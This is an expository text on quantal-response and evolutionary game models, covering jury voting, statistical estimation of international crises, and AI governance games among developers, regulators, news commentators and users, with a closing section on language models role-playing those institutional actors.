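A jury that must be unanimous to convict resembles the volunteer's dilemma, since one vote to acquit is enough to prevent a conviction. Suppose that the defendant is as likely to be guilty as innocent, that each of six jurors has a private clue that is right 70% of the time, and that the other jurors vote according to their clues. A juror whose clue points to innocence affects the verdict only if the other five vote to convict. Five clues would then point to guilt and one to innocence, making the defendant guilty with probability 97%, so she should vote to convict.

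If everybody reasoned this way, the votes would carry no information. In equilibrium, jurors whose evidence suggests innocence vote to convict only 31% of the time in a jury of three and 65% in a jury of six. An innocent defendant is then convicted 14% of the time by three jurors and 19% by six. Timothy Feddersen and Wolfgang Pesendorfer concluded more generally in 1998 that a unanimity rule can convict more innocent people than majority rule, and that larger juries may make the problem worse.

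Serena Guarnaschelli, Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey tested this in 2000 with clues of the same accuracy. Under unanimity, participants with a clue of innocence voted to convict 36% of the time in juries of three and 48% in juries of six. When the same people voted under majority rule in juries of three, such participants voted to convict 6% of the time, so they were responding to the rule. Nageeb Ali and co-authors later found similar rates under unanimity, 35% and 52%, with different procedures and participants. Voting this way is more sophisticated than bidding in the takeover problem, where most people don't consider what it would mean if their offer succeeded.

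But the jurors in juries of six voted to convict less often than equilibrium predicts, which reverses the conclusion about false convictions. At the observed voting rates, a unanimous jury of three convicts an innocent defendant about 15% of the time and a unanimous jury of six about 5%, compared with about 24% for a jury of six deciding by majority. QRE predicts this reversal because a larger jury is more likely to include at least one juror who votes to acquit, just as a larger group is more likely to include a volunteer.

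The same noise makes juries more likely to acquit guilty defendants. Unanimous juries of six acquitted 73% of guilty defendants, compared with 21% under majority rule. Holding a non-binding vote before the binding one cut the unanimous juries' rate to 44%, because jurors mostly voted according to their clues in the first vote and then followed the majority.

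## Governments in international crises

A government that threatens its neighbour has to guess what the other side will do. Political scientists long studied wars with statistical methods that left this guess out, usually logit regression, which adds up weighted features of a situation, such as military strength and alliances, and converts the total into a probability. Signorino (1999), in *Strategic Interaction and the Statistical Analysis of International Conflict*, argued that such methods can mislead because a state's decision to attack depends on the reply it expects. He proposed using the game itself as the statistical model, with noisy choice built in so that a single unexpected war could not refute it.

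### A two-step crisis

Suppose country A can challenge country B over a border province or leave things as they are. If A challenges, B either concedes and loses 1, or resists and loses 2 in the war that follows. A gains 1 if B concedes, loses 1 in a war and gets 0 if it does not challenge.

Exact reasoners would never fight over this. B would concede because war costs it more, and A, foreseeing that, would challenge every time.

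Now suppose both governments choose by the logit rule with λ = 1. Resisting is worth 1 less to B than conceding, so B resists with probability 1 / (1 + e¹), or 27%. A anticipates this and values a challenge at 0.73 × 1 − 0.27 × 1 = 0.46, so it challenges with probability 1 / (1 + e^(−0.46)), or 61%. There is no challenge 39% of the time, a concession 45% of the time and a war 16% of the time, although both sides would prefer a concession to a war.

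The noisy version also shows why wars are hard to study with an ordinary regression. Suppose both governments choose more precisely, with λ = 3, and B still loses 1 by conceding, while its loss from war varies.

| Cost of war to B | B resists if challenged | A challenges | Chance of war |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5% | 94% | 4% |
| 1.5 | 18% | 87% | 16% |
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| 0.5 | 82% | 13% | 11% |
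| 0 | 95% | 6% | 6% |

B gives in if war would hurt B badly, and A leaves B alone if war would hurt B little. War is most likely in between, where A cannot tell what B will do. A logit regression can only fit a chance of war that steadily rises or steadily falls as B gets stronger, so it might well show that B's strength has no effect.

### What an ordinary regression misses

The problem remains even when researchers look only at whether A attacked, as Signorino and Yilmaz (2003) showed with artificial data in *Strategic Misspecification in Regression Models*. It therefore does not arise only because "no war" combines crises that B settled by conceding with crises that never began.

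Researchers simulated 2,000 crises using a two-step game like the one above. Three things varied and carried equal weight in the payoffs: how much the attacker valued a concession, how much it valued war, and how much the defender valued war. They then ran a logit regression on the attackers' decisions and repeated the process 2,000 times. The estimates correctly showed that attackers cared about their own payoffs, but the average effect of the defender's payoff was zero to three decimal places. Anyone relying on the regression would have concluded that attackers don't care whether the defender is willing to fight, although the simulated attackers always took it into account.

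The estimated effect is zero because the regression averages two opposite effects. A defender who is likely to fight deters attackers that want an easy concession but encourages attackers that would rather have the war. The simulation contained equal numbers of each kind, and the regression allows only one effect for all attackers. More data would not help, because the formula doesn't distinguish between the two kinds.

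The exact cancellation results from the set-up, however. In Signorino and Yilmaz's formula, the sign of the estimate depends on whether the average attacker prefers war or a concession. Most real attackers would presumably prefer a concession, so an ordinary regression on real crises should show that determined defenders deter attacks. It would still misestimate the size of this effect and which attackers it applies to.

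A defender has to choose between fighting and conceding only if somebody has attacked it, and attackers avoid countries they expect to fight back, so the defenders in crisis data are not typical. By the early 2000s researchers were correcting for this with selection models, which allow the unmeasured influences on the attacker's and defender's decisions to be correlated but leave out the attacker's expectations about the defender. In the simulations in *Strategy and Selection in International Relations* (Signorino, 2002), leaving out the expectations was a more serious error than leaving out the correlation. The usual selection models performed better only where states knew almost nothing about each other's preferences or weren't acting strategically.

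These simulations show what goes wrong if states anticipate replies, but they can't show whether states do. Signorino's 1999 article also used real data to test a well-known theory, the war game that Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and David Lalman published in 1992. When he estimated it as a game, he found "at best modest" support for it.

### Fifty-eight crises

The two-step game closely fits crises in which one country threatens a smaller one and a third country, the defender, has to decide whether to fight for the smaller country. Signorino and Tarar (2006), in *A Unified Theory and Test of Extended Immediate Deterrence*, applied the game to 58 such crises between 1885 and 1983, collected by Paul Huth and Bruce Russett. The attacker used force in 24.

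Signorino and Tarar estimated how much each side valued each outcome. Defenders were more willing to fight if they were democracies, had nuclear weapons, had stronger forces near the scene, or had an alliance or a lot of trade with the threatened country. They were less willing if they supplied most of that country's weapons, perhaps because they sent arms as a substitute for fighting. Attackers were more inclined to leave things as they were if the defender matched their military preparations without exceeding them and bargained firmly but flexibly. Huth's earlier analysis had found no effect on deterrence from several of these factors, including nuclear weapons and alliances.

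Surprisingly, alliances were also associated with attackers that valued war more highly. Signorino and Tarar suggest that an attacker that sees an alliance expects the defender to fight, and so starts a crisis only if it is ready for war. If so, the alliance has deterred the less determined attackers before the crisis enters the data. The game cannot represent this because it begins after the threats have been made.

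The model matched 93% of the outcomes and 96% of the decisions about whether to attack. Predicting "no attack" every time would have matched 59% of those decisions. But Signorino and Tarar estimated the model on the same 58 crises, and it still had 21 adjustable parameters after they dropped the variables that made no significant difference. They also used a significance threshold of 8%, where most researchers would use 5%.

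The size of the estimates is another reason for caution. Nuclear weapons add an estimated 6.65 to a defender's payoff from war, on a scale where the unmeasured part of each payoff has a standard deviation of 1. That is enough to raise a government's chance of fighting from 1% to 99%. Effects this large often appear when a model fits a small set of cases almost perfectly. The findings about which factors mattered are more believable than the estimates of how much they mattered, but neither has been tested on fresh data in the way Wright and Leyton-Brown tested models of laboratory games.

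### Is the full game necessary?

Estimating a whole game takes more work than running a regression, and some political scientists doubted that it was worth the effort. *In Defense of Comparative Statics* (Carrubba, Yuen and Zorn, 2007) proposed three simpler statistical methods for testing a game's comparative statics, which are predictions about which way behaviour should move when one payoff changes. In the two-step crisis, as B's payoff from war rises, A should challenge less often and B should resist more often, while the chance of war may rise or fall. A researcher can derive these predictions on paper and then test them with one of the three methods.

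In *On Formal Theory and Statistical Methods* (2007), Signorino answered Carrubba and colleagues that comparative statics did apply to his models, but that the procedure they recommended was no simpler than his own. He also said that he and his colleagues had already introduced all three methods. Carrubba and colleagues responded in *Reply to Signorino* (2007).

If Signorino was right about the methods, the practical disagreement was small. An approach he developed with Muhammet Bas and Robert Walker takes little extra effort and needs only two ordinary regressions. The researcher first estimates how government B responds to challenges, then uses the result to predict how likely B is to resist in each potential crisis. That prediction, which the usual method leaves out, goes into the regression for government A's decision whether to challenge.

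### What a threat reveals

In the two-step game, A has nothing further to decide once B resists, but in many crises A can still back down, so B has to judge whether A will fight. Suppose that 40% of governments in A's position are willing to fight and always challenge, and that the other 60% bluff by challenging one time in five. After a challenge, the chance that A will fight is 0.40 / (0.40 + 0.12), or 77%. B might sensibly give in at that point, even if it would have resisted an opponent who was 40% likely to fight.

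The simplest noisy models give each move its own independent noise, so an opponent cannot learn from a state's challenge what that state will do next. Esarey, Mukherjee and Moore (2008), in *Strategic Interaction and Interstate Crises*, therefore added private information to quantal response equilibrium. In their model, each state has characteristics hidden from its opponent, such as its resolve or the political damage its leader would suffer at home for backing down, and the opponent learns about them from the state's moves. The method also estimates how much these hidden characteristics affect behaviour.

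People learn from threats, though imperfectly. In *Belief Updating in Sequential Games of Two-Sided Incomplete Information* (Tingley and Wang, 2010), 96 undergraduates repeatedly played a three-step crisis game with changing partners. Each player had a private number, 0 on average, that was added to their payoff from fighting. After seeing the opponent's move, players estimated the opponent's number and earned more for accuracy. A challenger who backed down lost 0.3 in one version of the game and 0.1 in the other.

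| Cost of backing down | Responder's estimate after a challenge, equilibrium | Responder's estimate after a challenge, observed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.94 | 0.77 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 0.58 |

In equilibrium, players with the lowest numbers do not challenge when the penalty for backing down is large, so a responder can infer that a challenger's number is not among the lowest. When the penalty is small, everybody challenges, and a responder learns nothing from a challenge. Responders did believe that challengers had higher numbers when the penalty was large, but the difference between the two versions was about a fifth of what equilibrium predicts.

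Much of that shortfall comes from the low-cost version, where equilibrium may be a worse guide than a model of noisy choice. In that version, a player with a very low number gains only about 0.04 in equilibrium by challenging. Someone who chooses noisily would often not challenge for so small a gain, so a challenge would suggest a higher number after all. But Tingley and Wang also found that players updated their beliefs less than they should have.

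Given their stated beliefs about their opponents, responders picked the better option 91% of the time in the low-cost version and 95% in the high-cost version. This is a lenient test, because it assumes that challengers went on to play as equilibrium predicts, and many different beliefs would have justified the same choice. Still, it suggests that these players' mistakes came mostly from misjudging their opponents rather than from acting badly on their judgements.

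### Is a government one player?

All of these models treat a state as a single player with settled preferences. In a crisis that lasts for months, the cabinet deciding whether to fight may not be the one that made the threat, and even the same leader may have changed their mind. Bas, Signorino and Whang (2013), in *Knowing One's Future Preferences*, represent a state by two agents, one who makes the threat and one who later decides whether to carry it out. The correlation between their private preferences is ρ (rho). A threat is most informative at ρ = 1, when the two agents are effectively one person, and uninformative at ρ = 0.

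Earlier models assumed one extreme or the other. In simulations, Bas and colleagues found that estimating ρ from the data worked about as well as assuming an extreme value when that value was correct, and clearly better than assuming either extreme when the true value lay in between. They then applied the method to 93 crises from 1919 to 1931, in which the target gave in 44 times, the challenger backed down 12 times and the challenger stood firm 37 times. With only 12 cases of backing down, the data contain little information about how often governments abandon their threats.

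When the player is a government, noise in its choices can have several explanations. In the two-step crisis at λ = 1, B resists 27% of the time although it would lose less by conceding. That 27% may be the share of crises in which B underestimates its losses from war badly enough to prefer fighting. It may instead be the share in which a hawkish defence minister wins the argument in a divided cabinet. Graham Allison's *Essence of Decision*, a 1971 study of the Cuban missile crisis, made this kind of bargaining between officials a standard explanation of foreign policy. Or B may be making no mistake, because in 27% of crises the province matters to it for reasons that neither A nor the analyst can see.

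As in matching pennies, the choices alone do not show which explanation is right. Better intelligence about the losses a war would bring would correct a misjudgement, but it would help a divided cabinet only if it changed which side won the argument. A long record of crises might distinguish the explanations, since a government with lasting private reasons would resist every time, but few pairs of countries have fought over the same thing often enough to provide one.

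Researchers have chosen between these readings partly for convenience. Signorino and Yilmaz assumed misjudgement because it made the mathematics easier, and noted that their conclusions would also hold for the alternatives. Signorino and Tarar assumed both private information and ignorance on the analyst's part.

Imperfect information can lead to conflict even without bounded rationality. *Mistrust, Misperception, and Misunderstanding* (Acemoglu and Wolitzky, 2023) analyses three ways this can happen. States may be unsure of each other's aims or strength, see each other's actions imperfectly, or be wrong about what the other side believes. A government that mobilises because of a false report that its neighbour has done so may be reasoning perfectly well.

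### Do democracies make more mistakes?

Bas (2012), in *Democratic Inefficiency?*, tried to measure the noise in governments' decisions and find out which governments have more of it. Alexander Hamilton and Alexis de Tocqueville had doubted that government by many people could conduct foreign policy well, while Kenneth Waltz argued in the 1960s that officials who must answer to a legislature are more competent. Bas applied the two-step game to disputes from 1919 to 1999, letting the size of the noise vary with the type of government, the leader's age and experience, and whether the country was a major power.

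Decisions were noisier in democracies. Moving from the most autocratic to the most democratic score raised the variance of a challenger's noise by 20% to 43%, and more than doubled it for a country deciding how to answer an attack. Bas argues that voters misjudge foreign policy and democratic leaders have to follow them. On this account, the leader is acting rationally to stay in office, and the decision is a mistake only from the country's point of view. His example is Jimmy Carter's failed attempt to rescue the American hostages in Iran in April 1980, in which eight Americans died. Just before it, only 12% of Americans supported Carter's peaceful approach, and his secretary of state had advised him to wait.

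The model can also estimate the probability that a choice was wrong, up to a limit of 50%, where choosing is no better than tossing a coin. The average was 6% for countries deciding whether to start a conflict and 36% for countries deciding whether to resist an attack.

That last figure is so close to chance that it may reflect flaws in the model more than random choices by governments. The payoffs rest on a few general measures, such as relative military strength, a country's satisfaction with the status quo and its type of government. If these measures leave out what a threatened government is worried about, a sensible decision will look random. Bas gives a similar explanation for major powers, which were noisier than other countries when they started conflicts. He suggests that they have more varied interests around the world. The same could be true of democracies, whose governments answer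 to more groups, and the data can't distinguish varied interests from errors by the public. His result is good evidence that the model predicts democracies less well, but weak evidence that they make worse decisions.

### Politicians and officials as subjects

Experiments avoid the problem of unknown payoffs, but nearly all use students. Two studies tested people who do this kind of work. In 2014 Brad LeVeck and co-authors had 102 policy and business leaders, with an average of 21 years' experience in international diplomacy or policy strategy, play the ultimatum game. They refused low offers more often than students and the general public, and the more experienced leaders demanded more. In 2018 Lior Sheffer and co-authors gave decision problems to serving politicians in Belgium, Canada and Israel. The politicians were more inclined than ordinary citizens to keep investing in a failing project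 because they had already spent money on it, and more attached to whichever policy was presented as the status quo. Their willingness to take risks also depended strongly on how the options were described.

Experience evidently did not remove these habits, but the two results should be interpreted differently. Refusing a low offer loses money in a game played once. However, someone who negotiates for a living may have learned that a reputation for refusing bad deals is valuable, and may bring the habit into the laboratory. Such a habit is less a bias than a rule of thumb like the construction executives', which worked well in their own trade and badly in an unfamiliar auction. Continuing to spend on a failing project is harder to defend in this way, although a politician who abandons one may lose votes at the next election.

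Neither study can show how experience changes a person, because politicians differ from other citizens before they take office. Both studies also tested individuals, whereas a cabinet decides as a group. In other experiments, teams sometimes reasoned better than their members and sometimes worse.

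## AI developers, regulators and news media

AI regulation is too new to have much of a record to test models against, and Balabanova, Bashir and colleagues (2025) argue in *Media and responsible AI governance* that the technology changes too quickly to wait for one. They modelled the problem as a game between AI developers, regulators, users and commentators, meaning journalists and other opinion leaders who report on AI. They asked when commentators can get developers to build safe systems, and whether commentators do more good by investigating developers or regulators.

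News reporting has sometimes changed what AI companies do. *Can Media Act as a Soft Regulator of Safe AI Development?* (Correia da Fonseca, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of OpenAI, whose contracts stopped departing employees from criticising the company. OpenAI removed the clauses after Vox reported on them.

### Four groups with two options each

The game adds commentators to an earlier model of users, developers and regulators. *Trust AI Regulation?* (2024) found that some trust and safe development emerge in that earlier model if governments reward regulators who do their job well and AI is not too risky to use. It left open how users would find out what developers and regulators were doing.

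In the larger game, each encounter involves one member of each group. Balabanova and colleagues used the numbers below in most of their calculations.

| Group | Options | Gains | Costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commentators | Investigate, or report without investigating | b for a correct report | c for investigating, w for a wrong report |
| Users | Follow the reports, or never adopt AI | 4 from a safe system, 0.8 from an unsafe one | None |
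| Developers | Build a safe system or an unsafe one | 4 if the user adopts it | 0.5 for safety, or a fine of 1.5 if an effective regulator catches them |
| Regulators | Regulate effectively or not | 4 if the user adopts, and a bonus for catching an unsafe developer | 0.5 or 5 for regulating, up to 0.5 for imposing a fine |

Regulators gain from adoption because, for example, taxes on AI sales might fund them. Commentators who investigate always report correctly. Those who don't are wrong with probability p, which the researchers set at 0.5, so their reports are no better than coin tosses. (One passage in the article defines p as the chance of being right, but the payoff tables use it for the chance of being wrong. At 0.5 it makes no difference.)

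### When it pays to investigate

Let y be the share of users who follow the reports. Users who ignore a commentator neither reward nor punish her, so investigating earns her yb − c on average, and guessing earns her y[(1 − p)b − pw]. Investigating is better when

y × p × (b + w) > c

If everybody follows the reports, p is 0.5, and b and w are both 1, the left side is 1. An investigation is then worthwhile at a cost of 0.5 but not at 5. To justify a cost of 5, the reward and the penalty would have to add up to more than 10. At a cost of 0.5, an investigation is worthwhile only if more than half of users follow the reports.

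This dependence on an audience can leave everyone stuck in a bad outcome. Suppose that an unsafe system harms its user, giving a payoff of −0.4 instead of 0.8. If users ignore the commentators, commentators have no reason to investigate, developers have no customers to lose by being unsafe, and regulators have nobody to catch. A single user who starts to follow the reports will find them no more informative than coin tosses. This is a Nash equilibrium, and a better one can exist alongside it, as with Rowena and Colin's harbour and café.

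### Copying instead of calculating

Balabanova and colleagues don't assume that players work any of this out. They use evolutionary game theory, a field with roots in biology that studies how successful strategies spread through a population. At each step, a randomly chosen player compares her average payoff with that of another member of her group, and copies that member's option with probability

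1 / (1 + exp(−β × payoff gap))

where the gap is how much more the other member earns and β sets how strongly it matters. Occasionally a player tries an option at random. This process is an example of imitation dynamics.

The curve is the same as in quantal response with two options, with β in place of the precision λ. But a quantal response player compares her own two options, while an imitator compares her result with someone else's. Imitators therefore cannot adopt an option that nobody in the group uses, except by random experiment.

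The difference also matters for how decisive a group is. Suppose that nobody investigates or regulates, so that unsafe developers earn 2 on average and safe ones 1.5. At a precision of 0.1, a quantal response player would choose the unsafe option 51% of the time. Balabanova and colleagues also set β at 0.1, but with 100 developers who copy each other. If one developer switches to an option that earns g more than the others get, the chance that it spreads to the whole group of N is

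(1 − e^(−βg)) / (1 − e^(−βgN))

If one developer in a safe group becomes unsafe, the rest of the group ends up copying it about 1 time in 20. The reverse happens about 1 time in 3,000. If developers rarely experiment, the whole group is therefore unsafe more than 99% of the time. Although each choice of whether to copy is almost 50/50, the group behaves like a single quantal response player with a precision of 9.9.

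Players can use the same curve without copying anyone. *Evolution of noisy learning in games* (2025) models a player who compares her current strategy with another of her own, chosen at random. If she has two options and her opponents don't change their strategies, she eventually chooses each option as often as the logit rule predicts.

Copying is a worse guide when players differ, because a strategy that works well for one may not work well for another. Foster, Knight and Krapohl (2026) proved in *The Cooperation Ceiling* that, in social dilemmas where defectors earn more than cooperators, cooperation cannot rise above a certain limit among players who learn only from each other's payoffs. Players who weigh their own alternatives can exceed that limit. Balabanova and colleagues' model leaves out this problem because all its developers are identical.

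Experiments on whether people copy successful players have given mixed results. In *Do people imitate when making decisions?*, Grujić and Lenaerts (2020) placed 144 participants in groups of 16 on a virtual grid, where each played 50 rounds of a prisoner's dilemma with four neighbours. Some could see what their neighbours earned, while others saw only their neighbours' choices. Those who saw the earnings tended to copy more successful neighbours, and did so more as the gap in earnings grew, as the formula assumes.

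Some behaviour that looks like imitation may have another cause. In *Consistent Strategy Updating in Spatial and Non-Spatial Behavioral Experiments*, players' choices matched their best-earning neighbour's previous choice about 75% of the time. But defection nearly always earned the most, so anyone who simply defected appeared to be imitating.

### Investigating developers

Suppose that all users follow the reports. A developer's payoffs then depend on who is watching.

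| | Safe developer earns | Unsafe developer earns |
|---|---|---|
| Commentators investigate developers | 3.5 | 0 |
| Commentators guess, regulators are effective | 1.5 | 1.25 |
| Commentators guess, regulators are not effective | 1.5 | 2 |

Investigation by commentators is the strongest deterrent because an exposed developer loses the whole sale. It also leaves effective regulators with nothing to do, since nobody adopts the unsafe systems they might have caught. Regulating then uses their resources without any benefit. When Balabanova and colleagues fixed the commentators' behaviour to always investigate, developers settled on building safe systems, users on trusting the reports and regulators on not regulating.

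This can work even if only some commentators investigate. If a share x of them do and the rest guess, a developer gains 4x − 0.5 by being safe when there is no effective regulator, so it breaks even when one commentator in eight investigates.

### Investigating regulators

Commentators who investigate regulators tell users whether the regulator is effective, and users adopt AI only if the regulator is effective. An effective regulator then receives a payoff of 4 minus the cost of regulating, while an ineffective one receives nothing. Developers act safely because they would otherwise be fined and receive 2.5 instead of 3.5.

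Cooperation by everybody is stable as long as commentators benefit from investigating, regulation costs less than 4, and the fine is larger than the cost of safety. Balabanova and colleagues found that it was stable for a wide range of values, but not when regulation cost 5 and even unsafe AI was of some use.

Commentators can encourage safety under a wider range of conditions by investigating developers than by investigating regulators. If safety cost 2 instead of 0.5, developers under an effective regulator would rather pay the fine of 1.5, but developers investigated by commentators would still choose safety to avoid losing a sale worth 4. However, in the model, both kinds of investigation cost commentators the same. It may well be harder to find out whether a complex AI system is safe than whether an agency carries out its audits, in which case investigating regulators could be the better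 choice.

### When reporting collapses

Balabanova and colleagues also let the commentators copy each other, usually setting the cost of an investigation at 5. When both the reward for being right and the penalty for being wrong were low, commentators stopped investigating and more developers built unsafe systems. Users kept following the reports because even an unsafe system was worth 0.8 to them. Users earned 0.4 on average, compared with the 4 they would have earned from safe systems and accurate reports.

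Regulators did not make up for the commentators' guessing. When commentators guess, users adopt only half of the unsafe systems, so an effective regulator earns its bonus, worth 1, half of the time. The expected bonus of 0.5 just covers the regulator's cost of 0.5.

The researchers conclude that the cost of investigating is crucial, and recommend making developers and regulators, as well as AI systems, more transparent. The formula supports the direction of this advice, since lowering c makes investigation more attractive. But the payoffs are assumptions that nobody has measured. A cost of 5 exceeds everything a user gains from a safe system, and the researchers consider it less realistic than 0.5. The model therefore doesn't show whether real news organisations are above or below the threshold.

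The condition may also be harder to meet than the model suggests, because the model assumes that every wrong report is discovered. If only one in ten were discovered and the rest were accepted as correct, the most a commentator would spend on an investigation would fall from 1 to 0.1.

The model also keeps p at 0.5 however many developers are safe. In practice, a commentator could call every system safe without investigating, and would be wrong only as often as developers were unsafe. With b and w at 1 and an investigation costing 0.5, she would stop investigating once fewer than a quarter of developers were unsafe, so good reporting could make developers safe enough that commentators no longer investigate them.

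### Users who stop checking

Users can undermine it too. In Balabanova and colleagues' game, users must consult the reports before adopting AI. Correia da Fonseca and colleagues let users adopt AI without consulting reports, in a game with no regulators. Their users could also choose between a free news source that guesses and a paid one that is right 90% of the time.

If every developer is safe, a user who adopts AI blindly earns 0.4, while one who pays 0.05 for reliable news earns 0.31, because of the fee and because the news is sometimes wrong. Users therefore stop paying for it. Unsafe developers then do better because nobody is checking, and this makes reliable news worth paying for again. The shares of careful users and safe developers rise and fall in a cycle.

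Other starting points lead to a collapse in which developers are unsafe and there are no users. In one set of calculations, the cycle continued when half of the developers were safe at the start but collapsed when 45% were. Of more than a million starting mixtures, 38.6% collapsed. Simulations of smaller groups recovered from the collapse because a few players always experimented at random. Cooperation also broke down if reliable news cost more than about 0.35 or safety cost more than about 0.25, in a game where a sale was worth 0.4 to a developer.

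These games include only harm to the user. Users have no reason to avoid a system that harms only other people, so the press could not restrain its developer by driving users away.

### Can regulators copy each other?

The model's weakest assumption is that 100 identical regulators can see how well the others are doing and switch to whatever strategy works best. Many countries have only a few agencies that deal with AI, and legislation sets their duties. An agency that neglects its work doesn't lose its place to a more successful one, and agencies don't publish anything like a payoff. Copying is more plausible among companies. Some British electricity companies copied each other's prices when their new market opened, but they could see every bid.

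*Trust or Check?* (Bashir, Song and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by treating regulation as a fixed penalty for unsafe developers. Users meet the same developer repeatedly and can check its behaviour at a cost. Trust means checking less often. The model has three long-run outcomes: unsafe systems that nobody adopts, unsafe systems that most people adopt, and safe systems that most people adopt. Safe, widely adopted systems arise when the penalty is larger than the cost of safety and users can still afford to check now and then. The findings were similar when players learned by trial and error from their own results, which suggests that they do not depend on players copying one another.

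### Language models in institutional roles

Balabanova and colleagues also gave the four roles to language models. In each one-round game, either OpenAI's GPT-4o or Mistral Large played all four. Both models were already old by late 2026. The prompt described the situation and listed the payoffs for all 16 combinations of choices, and each player picked "Option A" or "Option B".

Commentators investigated when the reward for a correct report was high enough, and those played by GPT-4o did so more readily than those played by Mistral Large. When there was no reward, commentators investigated more if the penalty for errors was larger. Developers mostly built safe systems when commentators were investigating them, and regulators almost never regulated.

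These results partly agree with the copying model, but the test was easy. In the sample prompt the researchers print, a regulator earns more by not regulating, whichever of the eight combinations of choices the other players make. A language model that compares the numbers will choose that option, regardless of what it has learned about real regulators.

The choice of language model can reverse the effect of a policy. *Do LLMs trust AI regulation?* (Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues, 2025) used the same two models in the earlier game without commentators. When users could make their trust depend on the regulator's reputation, GPT-4o's players moved towards trust, safe systems and effective regulation, while Mistral Large's moved towards no trust, unsafe systems and no regulation.

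Over ten rounds, the developers and regulators played by GPT-4o became less cooperative, while those played by Mistral Large did so at first and then recovered. Buscemi and colleagues hypothesise that the language models' training data contain distrust of real institutions. A policymaker who consulted only one of these models would have drawn a confident and possibly wrong conclusion.

*The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulation in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 plays the strategy teams of six AI developers, a regulator and four kinds of funder over 40 months. Journalists and consumers follow fixed rules. The paper compares published benchmarks, which are standard tests of AI systems, with benchmarks whose questions stay secret. Keeping questions secret brought scores closer to users' actual satisfaction on 10 of 13 benchmarks and further from it on the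 other three. A few runs with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 gave similar results.

When simple rules replaced the language models, the simulation changed in the same direction on 12 of the 13 benchmarks, so most of the result came from the simulation's structure. In a small comparison on a different question, though, the language models and the rules produced different results on whether the market became more concentrated. Dave and colleagues use the simulation to generate hypotheses and do not claim that it predicts real markets.

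Le, Bui and colleagues (2026), in *Simulating AI Policy with Multi-Agent LLMs*, tested such role-playing against records of real AI policies. Language models had to predict which of 34 kinds of organisation each policy would help or harm. Asking one model about all the organisations at once worked better than giving each organisation its own simulated representative, scoring 0.07 to 0.12 higher on a scale from 0 to 1 with each of the three language models tested. The correct answers came from another language model's summaries of published expert analyses. The three tested models date from 2024 or earlier.

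Le and colleagues also tested whether the simulated organisations persuade each other. A representative took a particular action 5.8% of the time without prompting, 35.5% after hearing a partner's full argument for it, and 40.5% when the researchers only listed it as an available option. The apparent persuasion was therefore mostly the effect of mentioning the action.
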